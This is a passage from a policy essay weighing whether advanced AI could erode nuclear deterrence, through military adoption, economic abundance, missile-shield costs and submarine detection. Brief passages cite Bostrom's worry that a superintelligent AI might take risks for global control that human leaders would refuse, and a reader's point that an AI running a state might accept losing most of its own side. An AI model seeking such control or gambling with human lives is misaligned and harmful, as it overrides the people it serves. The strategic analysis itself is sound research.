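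On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company restricted how the military could use its models. Less than 24 hours later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as they began operations in Iran. Sullivan treats this as evidence that the military had already thoroughly integrated Claude. The dispute also suggests that military adoption can involve getting a private supplier's consent.

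The Pentagon still spends only a small share of its budget on AI. The four contracts could total $800 million, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of a year's American defence spending. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, reports that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", in which the important question is whose military culture can absorb the technology. Giving millions of people AI tools is also a much smaller step than relying on AI to find every target for a nuclear strike.

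As recently as November 2025, Generous and colleagues complained that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for its most important defence work. They blamed slow procurement and a lack of computing infrastructure. They believed China was ahead in this respect because its policy of "civil-military fusion" had already tied AI companies closely to the People's Liberation Army.

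The public evidence on China is thin. Generous and colleagues cite a Georgetown University study but don't say how many Chinese units use frontier models or for what purpose. AI Frontiers mentions about 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals, which indicate broad interest in AI but don't show what soldiers can use.

Even rapid adoption of AI might not give a leader confidence in a strike. Sullivan points out that secrecy and the confusion of war make it hard to find out whether a military AI system works.

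### Crash programmes

A government that believed it was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would probably ignore its ordinary procurement rules. The Manhattan Project still took about three years, from the US Army's takeover of the work in mid-1942 to the first nuclear test in July 1945. Money and political authority removed many obstacles, but the weapon designers had to wait for uranium and plutonium from plants that took up most of the budget. A crash programme to build a missile shield or place sensors throughout the oceans would face a similar wait, and a rival would probably notice construction on that scale.

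The Manhattan Project also saved time by not testing the design of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, because its physicists were sure it would work. Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate if the bomb failed. A failed disarming strike against Russia or China would bring nuclear retaliation, so an attacker would have much more reason to insist on trials.

War can make weapons trials much faster. Sullivan describes a Ukrainian programme, Test in Ukraine, that lets foreign companies try weapons at the front and receive results almost immediately, without waiting months for permits. This speeds up drone development because the front offers plenty of targets. Such a programme would be of little use to a navy that wanted to practise against missile submarines. A state could follow a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it could not try sinking them without starting a war.

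### Software for existing sensors

The adoption argument is much weaker when an attacker needs no new hardware. The United States already has satellites, missiles and warheads. If it lacked only the ability to recognise Chinese missile trucks in data it was already collecting, a software update might provide it. Winter-Levy acknowledges this exception, saying that AI could rapidly improve the processing of existing intelligence and that a rival might not know it had happened.

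During Israel's war in Gaza, according to Sullivan, AI systems called Lavender and Habsora helped the Israeli military increase the number of targets it identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Armed forces can evidently change how they choose targets very quickly when they want to. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the targets were correct, and the number found does not indicate how many were missed. Israel could also bomb its targets one after another, whereas an attacker trying to disarm China would have to find every launcher before firing.

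Cyberattacks need even less new equipment. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because it takes place on computers, where AI already works. Weisiger is less worried, noting that no cyberattack has disabled an entire society, even though Russia had every incentive to attempt one in Ukraine, and that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. But the Ukrainian case mostly shows the limits of human hackers, and a superintelligence might do better against any network that had to stay connected.

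Better software can extract only what sensors have recorded. If a submarine's noise never reached a microphone, or thick cloud and netting hid a truck every time a satellite passed, no analysis of the data would locate it. A software breakthrough might therefore expose many trucks within weeks but leave submarines hidden until the attacker had built and deployed better sensors. Slow military adoption would then protect the United States and Russia, which have strong submarine forces, better than it would protect China, whose six submarines carry relatively few warheads.

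### AI that does the integration work

Fearon and Winter-Levy mostly describe people adopting AI, but a superintelligence could do much of this work itself. It could write software to connect incompatible systems, run simulated exercises and operate many of the sensors without a trained crew. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that organisations hold much unwritten knowledge, so each may have to learn separately how to use AI. That would slow a superintelligence less than a human consultant if it could observe every exercise and interview every officer. Once it had solved a problem at one headquarters, it could apply the solution at the others immediately.

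A government would first have to give the AI access to secret networks and some authority over weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do this gradually, as a system proves reliable in less important work. The Pentagon's strategy suggests that leaders who feared losing a race might move faster. If they did, AI might reduce months or years of integration work to weeks. Production, physical trials and the president's doubts would still delay an attack, though one that relied on existing weapons and sensors would need little production.

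### When the defender is slow too

Slow institutions also delay countermeasures. Suppose, as before, that the rival starts to respond seven months after the attacker starts work. The times in the table are invented, except the 11 years for a new submarine, which is the Columbia class's figure.

| Time to build the attack | Time to build the countermeasure | Window |
|---|---|---|
| New sensors, 36 months | Netting and dummies, 3 months | None |
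| New sensors, 36 months | New submarine, 132 months | 8.6 years |
| New software, 3 months | Netting and dummies, 3 months | 7 months |
| New software, 3 months | New submarine, 132 months | 11.3 years |

Slow adoption helps the defender only when the attack takes longer to prepare than the countermeasure. Fearon and Winter-Levy have good reason to expect this if the attacker needs a missile shield or sensors throughout the ocean, while the defender can hang nets and scatter its trucks. But if the attacker needs only software and the defender needs new submarines, slow adoption leaves the defender exposed for years. Polaris suggests that a frightened government could build submarines much faster than the Columbia programme has, but probably not within months.

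Generous and colleagues fear that if AI accelerates science, the United States may be unable to modify its weapons quickly enough to keep them effective, and they doubt that modifications would fix every weakness an adversary's AI could find. They would rather prepare many different means of retaliation, including some the United States has developed but never deployed, so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all. They admit that this could invite a destabilising arms race. Preparing them would also take years, so a state would have to start well before it knew whether a fast takeoff was coming. A state that started too late would have to rely on what its forces could already do, such as sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its trucks.

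## The argument that abundance makes a first strike a worse gamble

A state that starts strengthening its forces too late may still be safe if its rival has little to gain by attacking. Some writers expect AGI to make every major power enormously rich. A rich state would have less need of the wealth it could gain by conquest, and it would lose more than a poorer state if its attack missed even one submarine and the victim retaliated. Its leader should therefore want a higher chance of success before ordering a disarming strike, so deterrence could hold even if AI made such strikes more likely to work.

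### Where the argument comes from

The argument mostly appears in passing or as part of a broader case against conflict. Its fullest statement is *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology. In his example, two parties each start with half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party seizes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with 0.15 units and is much worse off. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same grab leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler thinks that when resources grow this much, trying to take nearly everything would bring little extra benefit and would provoke a fight that the greedy party might lose. He calls outcomes in which all parties gain hugely "Paretotopia", after Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that makes somebody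 better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement.

Drexler writes about conflict in general and does not discuss disarming strikes in either piece. His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, does mention global destruction as a possible consequence of fighting.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closer to the nuclear case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in a counterpoint he does not necessarily endorse. The counterpoint is that a state sure of defeating its rival could still lose a great deal by fighting. A confrontation with China might divert American resources from explosive growth and forfeit the gains from trade, and any surviving Chinese weapons could still hit American cities.

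The growth lost to a war could outweigh the gains from conquest. If a country's economy were doubling every year, a war that stopped its growth for two years would leave it a quarter as rich as it would otherwise have been. Conquering an equally rich rival would only double its wealth, so it would still be half as rich as if it had stayed at peace. This argument fails once growth slows, because the delay then reduces wealth only slightly, while the conquered share is permanent. It also assumes that the war would disrupt the winner's economy for years, which the planner of a quick disarming strike would hope to avoid.

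### How fast extra wealth loses its value

People are reluctant to bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to expand it by 10%. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* takes both observations from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. These observations suggest that extra wealth is worth less to those who already have a lot, but the abundance argument depends on how much less it is worth.

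Suppose two states each own half of the world's wealth. A successful strike gives the attacker all of it, and retaliation for a failed one leaves the attacker with a tenth of it. If attacking has no other drawback, then under the decision rule derived earlier, a strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds *D*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the gain from success and *D* the loss from failure. The table gives this threshold for three ways of valuing wealth.

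| Value of wealth | Combined wealth of 1 | Combined wealth of 10 | Combined wealth of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to wealth | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| Minus one over wealth | 89% | 99% | 99.99% |

If value is proportional to wealth, growth multiplies the gain and the loss by about the same factor, so the attacker becomes barely more cautious.

On the logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Success always doubles the attacker's wealth, so *V* stays at 0.69 however rich the world becomes. The attacker becomes more cautious only because it loses more if it fails. When combined wealth is 1, failure cuts the attacker's wealth from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 1.61 on the logarithmic scale. When combined wealth is 10, failure cuts it from 5 to 0.1, a loss of 3.91.

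If value is minus one over wealth, each doubling of wealth adds half as much value as the one before. As combined wealth rises from 1 to 10, the gain from success falls from 1 to 0.1 and the loss from failure rises from 8 to 9.8. Only on this scale does abundance both reduce the gain from conquest and increase the loss from retaliation, as the abundance argument requires.

Drexler recognises that a logarithmic scale does not make conquest less attractive. A note to his essay compares doubling an income of $100,000 a year with doubling one of $100 million. The two count equally on a logarithmic scale, but he thinks most people would care far more about the first. He adds that this depends on what they already have when they choose. Somebody with $100,000 may regard $100 million and $200 million as almost equally wonderful, while somebody used to $100 million may badly want the second $100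 million. The argument is therefore strongest if leaders foresee the whole expansion and make a single decision about it. If they get used to each new level of wealth, the next doubling may tempt them as much as the last. In 2018 Drexler thought serious policy discussions could not yet even consider growth on this scale.

The table also assumes that retaliation would reduce every attacker to the same level of wealth, however rich it was before. If retaliation instead destroyed four-fifths of whatever the attacker had, the required chances would stay at 44, 70 and 89 per cent at every level of wealth. Actual losses would probably fall between these two cases, because a rich state could build shelters, spread out its factories and use robots to rebuild, but it could not bring back the people who died in its cities.

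### Whether AGI would make conquest more profitable

The argument so far assumes that the attacker captures everything its rival owned, which is more than a conqueror could expect today. *AGI and war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AGI would change this. Most of the value of production now goes to human workers, whom a conqueror cannot easily control. If the United States occupied Mexico, it would destroy much of what Mexicans produce and lose an important trading partner. Once AI did most of the work, people would get their income from property, which is easier to steal. The conqueror could also run the captured economy with copies of its own AI.

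If AGI lets a conqueror use more of what it captures, that could outweigh the extra caution that wealth brings. Suppose a conqueror today can use only a fifth of what its victim owned. On the logarithmic scale, with a combined wealth of 1, it needs a 90 per cent chance of success to justify attacking. If AGI raises combined wealth to 10 but lets the conqueror use everything, the required chance falls to 85 per cent. Combined wealth would have to reach about 90 before the attacker was as cautious as at the start. If value is instead minus one over wealth, the same change raises the required chance from 96 to 99 per cent.

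The hundreds of nuclear explosions in a disarming strike would also ruin some of the property the attacker wanted, and a defeated government could wreck its own data centres and factories. But land and minerals would mostly survive, and the smaller warheads that Pimpale describes would do less damage to everything else.

### Status, territory, ideology and space

Governments also compete for things that growth cannot multiply. Drexler predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in an age of abundance. That is plausible for fish and gas, but Beijing does not want Taiwan mainly for its resources. A China a thousand times richer might want it just as much. Drexler thinks wealth could soften rivalry over status. In his talk, he imagines a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while even the world's poorest have orbital spacecraft. But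 he concedes the desire for power over other people would remain a problem.

Ideology could divide states in new ways. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), the forum writer owencb imagines one side trying to build powerful AI while another opposes anyone introducing it. They might also disagree about whether people should be free to create AI systems that can suffer. Neither side could easily buy off the other in such disputes.

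Such motives make a strike more tempting, but greater wealth still discourages one somewhat. Suppose a government values supremacy over its rival as highly as a tenfold increase in its own wealth. On the logarithmic scale, it would attack with a 35 per cent chance of success when combined wealth was 1, but would want a 57 per cent chance when combined wealth was 10. It becomes more careful as it gets richer because it has more to lose, while supremacy is worth no more to it than before. A government that cares only about wealth would be much more careful still and would want an 85 per cent chance.

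An ambition to settle space is harder to satisfy. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, estimates that the matter and energy within humanity's eventual reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives. A government that wanted as many lives as possible would value twice as much space twice as highly. On that proportional scale, any chance of success above about 50 per cent would justify a strike.

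Rivals with this ambition could agree to divide space, but each would prefer a 60 per cent chance of the whole to a guaranteed half. Few politicians think this way. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom worries that a superintelligent AI might, and would then take risks for global control that human leaders would refuse. A president who relied on an AI to plan a strike would need to know that it shared his attitude to risk.

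### Rulers who would not bear the losses

All these calculations treat a state as one person who enjoys its wealth and suffers its losses. A ruler who already has palaces and private aircraft would live little better if the economy were ten times as large. The fear of losing national wealth restrains him only if he cares about his people or depends on their support.

AI could weaken that dependence. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that dictators might come to hope for absolute power without human supporters, and that even elected leaders might stop believing that voters would decide their future. Delaney, however, expects the US government to remain accountable enough to prefer a settlement, since the public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

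A ruler indifferent to his people may still fear retaliation, because it could kill him or leave him with very little to rule. But that fear would be about as strong in a poor country as in a rich one, so abundance does little to deter him.

### Fear as a motive for striking

A state may also attack because it expects to be worse off if it waits. In the late 1940s, the best-known supporters of a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. They feared what the Soviet Union would do once it had nuclear weapons, and were not after its wealth. The United States was already much richer, and becoming richer still would not have removed that fear.

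Abundance could make this fear worse, because a richer rival can afford more weapons. Lawfare describes how a country with AGI might also be tempted to attack before its rivals acquired it, and a state that is falling behind might strike before the leader becomes too strong.

Drexler believes that states could escape this problem with systems that work for defence but are useless for attack, so that one state's wealth would not have to threaten another's safety. He says the idea needs more investigation. Such systems could also undermine nuclear deterrence. If both sides could stop every missile, neither would need to fear a nuclear attack, but if only one could, it would have the missile shield that Hendrycks and colleagues list among their superweapons.

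To see whether abundance can offset the fear of domination, suppose a state on the logarithmic scale thinks that if it waits, there is an even chance its rival will dominate it. In the table's third column, domination would leave the state with 0.1, the same as nuclear retaliation would. In the last column, the state trusts its rival to leave it a tenth of the world's wealth.

| Combined wealth | Chance of success needed if waiting is safe | If domination means ruin | If domination leaves it a tenth |
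|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 85% | 42% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 46% | 84% |

Fear of ruin halves the chance of success a state would need before striking first, however rich it is. A terrified state in a world a thousand times richer would accept worse odds than a calm state would today. Growth cannot offset this, because a richer state has more to lose both by waiting and by attacking.

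### Promises to share

A trusted promise of a tenth of combined wealth makes no difference when that wealth is 1, because a tenth is then no better than ruin. When combined wealth is 1,000, the promise raises the chance of success a first strike needs from 46 to 84 per cent. Abundance and promises therefore discourage a first strike much better together than separately. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced many AI forecasters, made a related point about coups in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that parties in a democracy obey the rules when they expect to do better that way, and that they expect this partly because they do not think the winners will mistreat them.

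Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make the status quo more attractive than an attack. It is hard to convince a rival that such agreements will last. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before achieving dominance that would bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He mentions the possibility of building a commitment into American AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept this limit, and China would also need some way to verify it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes an AI arbiter that both sides understand and that has the authority to enforce a treaty, but says that nobody could yet trust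 one enough.

A state could instead share some of the benefits before it became dominant. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down and spread AI widely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). A country that already had its own advanced AI would depend less on its rival's generosity. Nuclear weapons could also help enforce a promise to share, because a country that can still retaliate can punish a rival for breaking it. Such a promise is therefore more believable while deterrence still works than it would be if AI had removed the other country's ability to retaliate.

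Offering wealth alone might not be enough. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* distinguishes sharing the benefits of AI from sharing power over it, and argues that many people and institutions want power for its own sake. The United States offered to share power over nuclear technology in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have placed American nuclear capacity under an international agency and required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes over nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted him.

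## The opposing view that a large AI lead would wear deterrence down

Pimpale argues in his AI Frontiers article, and at greater length in his technical essay, that a state might escape retaliation without a sudden breakthrough or a reckless leader. It could spend several years building satellites, missiles and interceptors that its rival could not afford to counter, until it no longer feared the few weapons likely to survive a first strike. He sets this scenario in the mid-2030s, when he expects AI to do most programming and routine office work and much engineering design. The AI need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China has a clear lead, and Russia appears only as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry.

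### Six requirements at once

Pimpale lists six things an attacker has to achieve together: prevent launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the missile trucks, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks the expense of doing all this has protected deterrence so far.

Interception matters most to Pimpale's argument because a shield can make up for failures elsewhere. In his longer essay, he grants that no shield is likely to stop an intact arsenal, but he thinks one might stop a few dozen missiles fired by a force that a first strike had already wrecked.

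He also thinks an attacker would have fewer weapons to find if it struck without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons, their bombers on known airfields and many of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, though it would still have to hit everything else before the rival could launch. Suppose China had two submarines on patrol and the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each. It would have an 81 per cent chance of sinking both, and if it missed one, its missile shield would have to stop twelve single-warhead missiles.

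However, the leader would find it hard to build a missile shield and still achieve surprise. Pimpale expects the shield to take three to five years to build and says nobody could disguise it. A government that saw its rival put thousands of interceptors into orbit would have good reason to move its own missile trucks out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale accepts that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a secret one. He assumes the leader's AI would defeat new countermeasures faster than the rival could produce them, and estimates that the leader would need two to five years to gain a disarming capability once its AI lead was large enough.

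Pimpale is also less reassured by the Cold War than Winter-Levy, who says the United States never came close to a splendid first strike. He says a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, at a time when the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. But the study made generous assumptions, and no president had to decide whether to trust it.

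### Whether AI could make weapons ten times cheaper

Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by an order of magnitude, even without progress in robotics. His main evidence is the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks most of this is mental work that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, components and technicians' wages.

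The Rocket Lab figures are accurate for 2024. The company's filings, as reproduced on edgar.tools, show $320 million in direct costs (51 per cent of the total), $174 million in research (28 per cent) and $132 million in administration and sales (21 per cent). In 2025 the shares were 48, 33 and 20 per cent.

These shares do not add up to a tenfold saving. If AI did all of Rocket Lab's research, administration and sales for free, the company's 2024 costs would have fallen by about half. A 90 per cent cut would also require its direct costs to fall by 80 per cent. At the other end of Pimpale's range, direct costs would still have to fall by about two-thirds. Pimpale argues that direct costs would fall because suppliers' prices also cover a lot of mental work. His example is the star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000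 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover its research and testing costs over a small number of sales.

Mass production would solve much of that problem without AI, because a company making 100,000 interceptors could spread its research costs across all of them, and a rival making thousands of decoys could do the same. AI would therefore save less on the mass-produced weapons Pimpale has in mind. Rocket Lab's research budget also pays for future rockets, so it overstates the research cost of the rockets it sells now.

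Pimpale's other statistic is weaker. He cites an index by Edward Felten and colleagues that gives aerospace manufacturing a score of 0.519 for exposure to AI, higher than about 70 per cent of industries. The index measures how closely the abilities that workers use match what AI can do, and does not estimate savings. Real estate has about the same score, and that is not evidence that houses will become ten times cheaper.

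A tenfold saving is therefore possible but unproven. It depends mostly on whether AI can reduce manufacturing costs, which Pimpale calls the central uncertainty. He notes that factories rely on unwritten knowledge that AI may not easily acquire, and that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

### The price of a shield

The United States is already planning a national missile shield called Golden Dome. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimated that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), about $730 billion of that would buy enough interceptors in orbit to destroy about ten missiles. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that this would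 take 7,800 interceptors, which could engage at most ten missiles at once.

Pimpale thinks AI and cheaper rockets could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion. Half would pay for the interceptors, at $100,000 each, and the rest for launching them at $100 a kilogram, a price he hopes SpaceX's Starship will reach. At today's price of about $1,600 a kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. The $100,000 is a guess, well below the $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money that he derives from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project.

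| Estimate | Interceptors | Missiles stopped at once | Total cost | Cost per missile stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, over 20 years | 7,800 | 10 | $730 billion | $73 billion |
| CBO, if AI cut costs tenfold | 7,800 | 10 | $73 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Pimpale, without replacements | 100,000 | 10 | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The CBO's figure includes sustaining the system for 20 years, while Pimpale's covers a single set of interceptors. If each set lasted five years, the four sets needed for 20 years would cost $80 billion, close to a tenth of the CBO's figure. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so if AI did cut costs tenfold, Pimpale would be right that a shield against one missed submarine was within a superpower's budget.

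But the same figures undermine Pimpale's claim that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to neutralise each dollar the other side spends. His article illustrates the claim with a $100,000 interceptor and a $1 million missile, as if one interceptor were enough to stop each missile. In his longer essay, he assumes that 10,000 interceptors must be in orbit to stop one missile, because most will be over the wrong part of the world when it takes off. Each further missile the rival fired from the same area would cost the attacker $2 billion in interceptors. A missile costs far less than that, even including its share of the cost of the submarine. The extra missile does have to survive the first strike, though, so adding one to a submarine helps the rival more than adding one to a silo. Pimpale recognises that a rival might group its submarines to overwhelm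 the interceptors overhead, but he says this would make the submarines easier to detect.

Ground-based interceptors look better for the attacker. The United States has 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and Pimpale says one surviving submarine could exhaust them. He expects their price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, although he thinks a more efficient company could cut it to a quarter of the current price without AI. Each also needs a $21 million silo, which would not become much cheaper. He thinks improved interceptors could very probably stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each.

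If each interceptor carried 20 small vehicles designed to collide with warheads, aiming ten vehicles at each of the 320 warheads would give a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. This assumes that each vehicle still had a 55 per cent chance of success and that failures were independent. The defence would need 160 interceptors and cost about $4 billion, including silos. If the rival added ten decoys for each warhead and the vehicles could not tell decoys from warheads, the cost would rise to about $42 billion, or about $390 billion with a hundred decoys per warhead. Pimpale suggests using lasers to identify decoys, but the attacker could test the lasers only against its own imitations of the rival's decoys. If the lasers failed, they might fail against every missile at once.

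General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, told Congress that outsiders estimate its cost by simply multiplying the cost of older systems, as reported in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). This supports Pimpale's view that old prices are a poor guide. But Guetlein also said that interceptors in space might be left out of the final design because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The CBO calls its $1.2 trillion estimate "one illustrative approach", as Hussein (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

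### Winning without a strike

A leader with a disarming capability might never have to use it. Pimpale suggests that if the leader built its forces openly, the rival might give in because it concluded that it could not survive a war. This partly avoids the problem that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, because while the leader would still doubt its plan, the rival would also doubt that its surviving weapons could get through. In Fearon's auction, that doubt would make the rival less willing to raise its bid. The rival might still refuse, because it would not know whether the leader was prepared to risk a nuclear war, and Pimpale admits that the leader would have an incentive to bluff.

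He expects any treaty to be painful for the weaker side. The leader would bargain based on the power it expected to have in a few years, and might demand minerals, open markets or most of the resources of outer space. To make its promises believable, it could deposit missile designs or an older AI model that the rival would receive if the leader broke the treaty.

As a last resort, the weaker state could threaten to explode bombs on its own territory that are designed to spread fallout, much like the nuclear-winter threat that Goldstein and Salib describe. Pimpale doubts that these bombs would destroy a distant enemy, since most fallout lands nearby, but he thinks they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the enemy's country and would probably deter even a state with a significant AI lead. This is a large concession, because it means that a determined state could keep a deterrent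 after its missiles had become useless, though at terrible risk to its own people and its neighbours.

### Arsenals that only buy time

*Superintelligence vs the second strike* accepts more of the case for deterrence. Its author thinks a state with a large lead might be able to disarm a rival but could not be certain enough to try, and that decoys and camouflage are cheap. A shield would take years to build and could miss weapons that arrived by torpedo, stealth bomber or smuggler. Reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Like Pimpale, the author thinks a strike and a shield might succeed together, though each would fail alone.

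The essay treats an arsenal mainly as a way to gain time, so its conclusion about each state depends on that state's AI. China has its own AI, so it could automate its industry and invent new ways to retaliate. These would keep the United States uncertain and give China more time, until new technology stopped arriving so quickly. The author therefore thinks the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent.

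Russia could not keep up in this way unless another country supplied it with computing power and advanced models. The essay describes a future in which the United States and China cover their territory with factories that build more factories, while Russia's economic influence shrinks until it has only nuclear threats left. Without invading, the United States could outgrow Russia until the Russian state collapsed, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to subdue, because they have fewer warheads and some depend on a stronger neighbour, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food.

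The Soviet precedent supports only part of this argument. Economic weakness helped end the Soviet Union, but nobody invaded it, and Russia inherited an arsenal that still deters attack. If Russia fell far behind, it could lose its influence and even its government while its weapons continued to prevent invasion, which is the main thing Fearon claims they do. The essay also predicts that advanced technology will eventually defeat the weapons themselves, but it does not specify which technology or when.

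The leading state could also make a series of small demands, none of them serious enough to justify a nuclear response. The essay's example is America building overwhelming conventional superiority and then pressing for Taiwan's independence. Its author recognises that this strategy is dangerous, because nobody can be sure in advance which demand a leader will find intolerable. That may depend on domestic politics or personal honour.

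The two authors therefore reject different parts of the case for deterrence.

| Premise | Pimpale | *Superintelligence vs the second strike* |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker must be nearly certain of destroying every weapon | Denies it, because a shield could stop the survivors | Accepts it for a strike alone, but thinks a shield might make up the difference |
| Countermeasures are cheap | Accepts it at first, but denies that they stay cheap compared with the leader's weapons | Accepts it for decoys and camouflage, but thinks a state without AI will run out of answers |
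| Rivals will have similar AI | Doubts that this will last | Accepts it for China, denies it for Russia and smaller powers |
| Armed forces adopt AI slowly | Assumes that they adopt it as fully as they can, but allows years for construction | Expects AI to speed up military research enormously, but allows years to build a shield |

Pimpale doubts that rivals would have similar AI because he predicts greater secrecy. He thinks American laboratories have roughly equal models partly because researchers change jobs and take their employers' secrets with them. If governments stopped these leaks, and the best AI helped to build its successor, a small lead could grow. He accepts that a disarming capability would be much harder to achieve with only a small lead.

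One reader of *Superintelligence vs the second strike* pointed out that AI systems can be dispersed and restored from backups, so an AI in charge of a state might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The author replied that a government that cares about its civilians needs a much larger lead before risking an attack. Once machines did most of the work, a government might care less about its people, but the author expected this to lead to more reckless bargaining rather than deliberate nuclear war. A reader of Pimpale's article argued that the danger could arrive well before the mid-2030s, because governments that merely expected to become vulnerable would rely more on launch on warning. Pimpale says much the same in his conclusion.

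### Fearon's objection to unlimited powers

Fearon objects to crediting AI with any power that physics permits. He calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He was not replying to Pimpale, since his chapter for Kreps and colleagues appeared nine months before Pimpale's article. In one of his examples, AGI produces a perfect missile shield, so the threatened state smuggles nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. The other side in the debate then supposes that AGI can detect every smuggler. Fearon replies, "That would really be something." He adds that if AGI could have such powers, racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy with it.

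The complaint is a strong one against both the unforeseen weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues allow for and the suggestion in *Superintelligence vs the second strike* that AI might take American weapons centuries ahead of a rival's. Nobody can estimate the cost of such weapons or plan a defence against them. But this shows only that the predictions are hard to discuss, and they could still be true. A strategist in 1900 could not have described a nuclear missile submarine, and would have been wrong to conclude that no such weapon would ever be built.

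The complaint mostly fails against Pimpale, who names technologies that engineers already understand and gives prices, quantities and a timetable that other people can check. Pimpale also exploits a gap in Fearon's own argument. Fearon says that AGI could overturn deterrence only by making possible either a successful disarming strike or a perfect or nearly perfect defence. He considers each separately and does not examine a fairly good strike combined with a fairly good defence. He also lists many countermeasures without estimating what they would cost or how long a state without AGI would need to build them.

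Some history supports Fearon. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, earlier attempts at missile defence were extremely expensive and could spur rivals to develop new ways to restore deterrence. Russia used American missile defences to justify both Poseidon and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But this pattern is untested when one side has much better AI.

Pimpale's cost estimates do not address Fearon's separate point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, and Pimpale himself lists the difficulty of coordinating one as an uncertainty. He also comes close to Calvinball when he says that the leader's AI will defeat countermeasures faster than the rival can invent them. That claim is too general to test because he specifies neither the countermeasures nor how the AI would defeat them. He is specific enough to test, however, when he claims that satellites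 could find most missile trucks even after they had left their garrisons.

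## Evidence on whether AI helps the searcher or the hider more

Engineers can check Pimpale's claim that satellites could find most missile trucks outside their garrisons, and some have published relevant calculations. Others have published calculations about submarines and missile shields. These studies mostly assume ordinary technical progress, so none of them settles what a superintelligence could do. But they help separate what better software could change from what it could not, such as the noise of the sea or the flight time of a missile.

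### Listening for submarines

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he relies on a study by Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) starts with the most important sensor, passive sonar, which listens for submarines without making any sound itself. Software has to decide repeatedly whether the latest stretch of sound contains a submarine or only noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000 times, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. A stricter setting removes most of the false alarms but misses more submarines, a trade-off that AI can improve but not remove.

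Stefanick reproduces estimates by Chinese naval researchers that American sonar could hear a Chinese submarine only from a short distance in the Miyako Strait, a passage near Okinawa about 250 kilometres wide.

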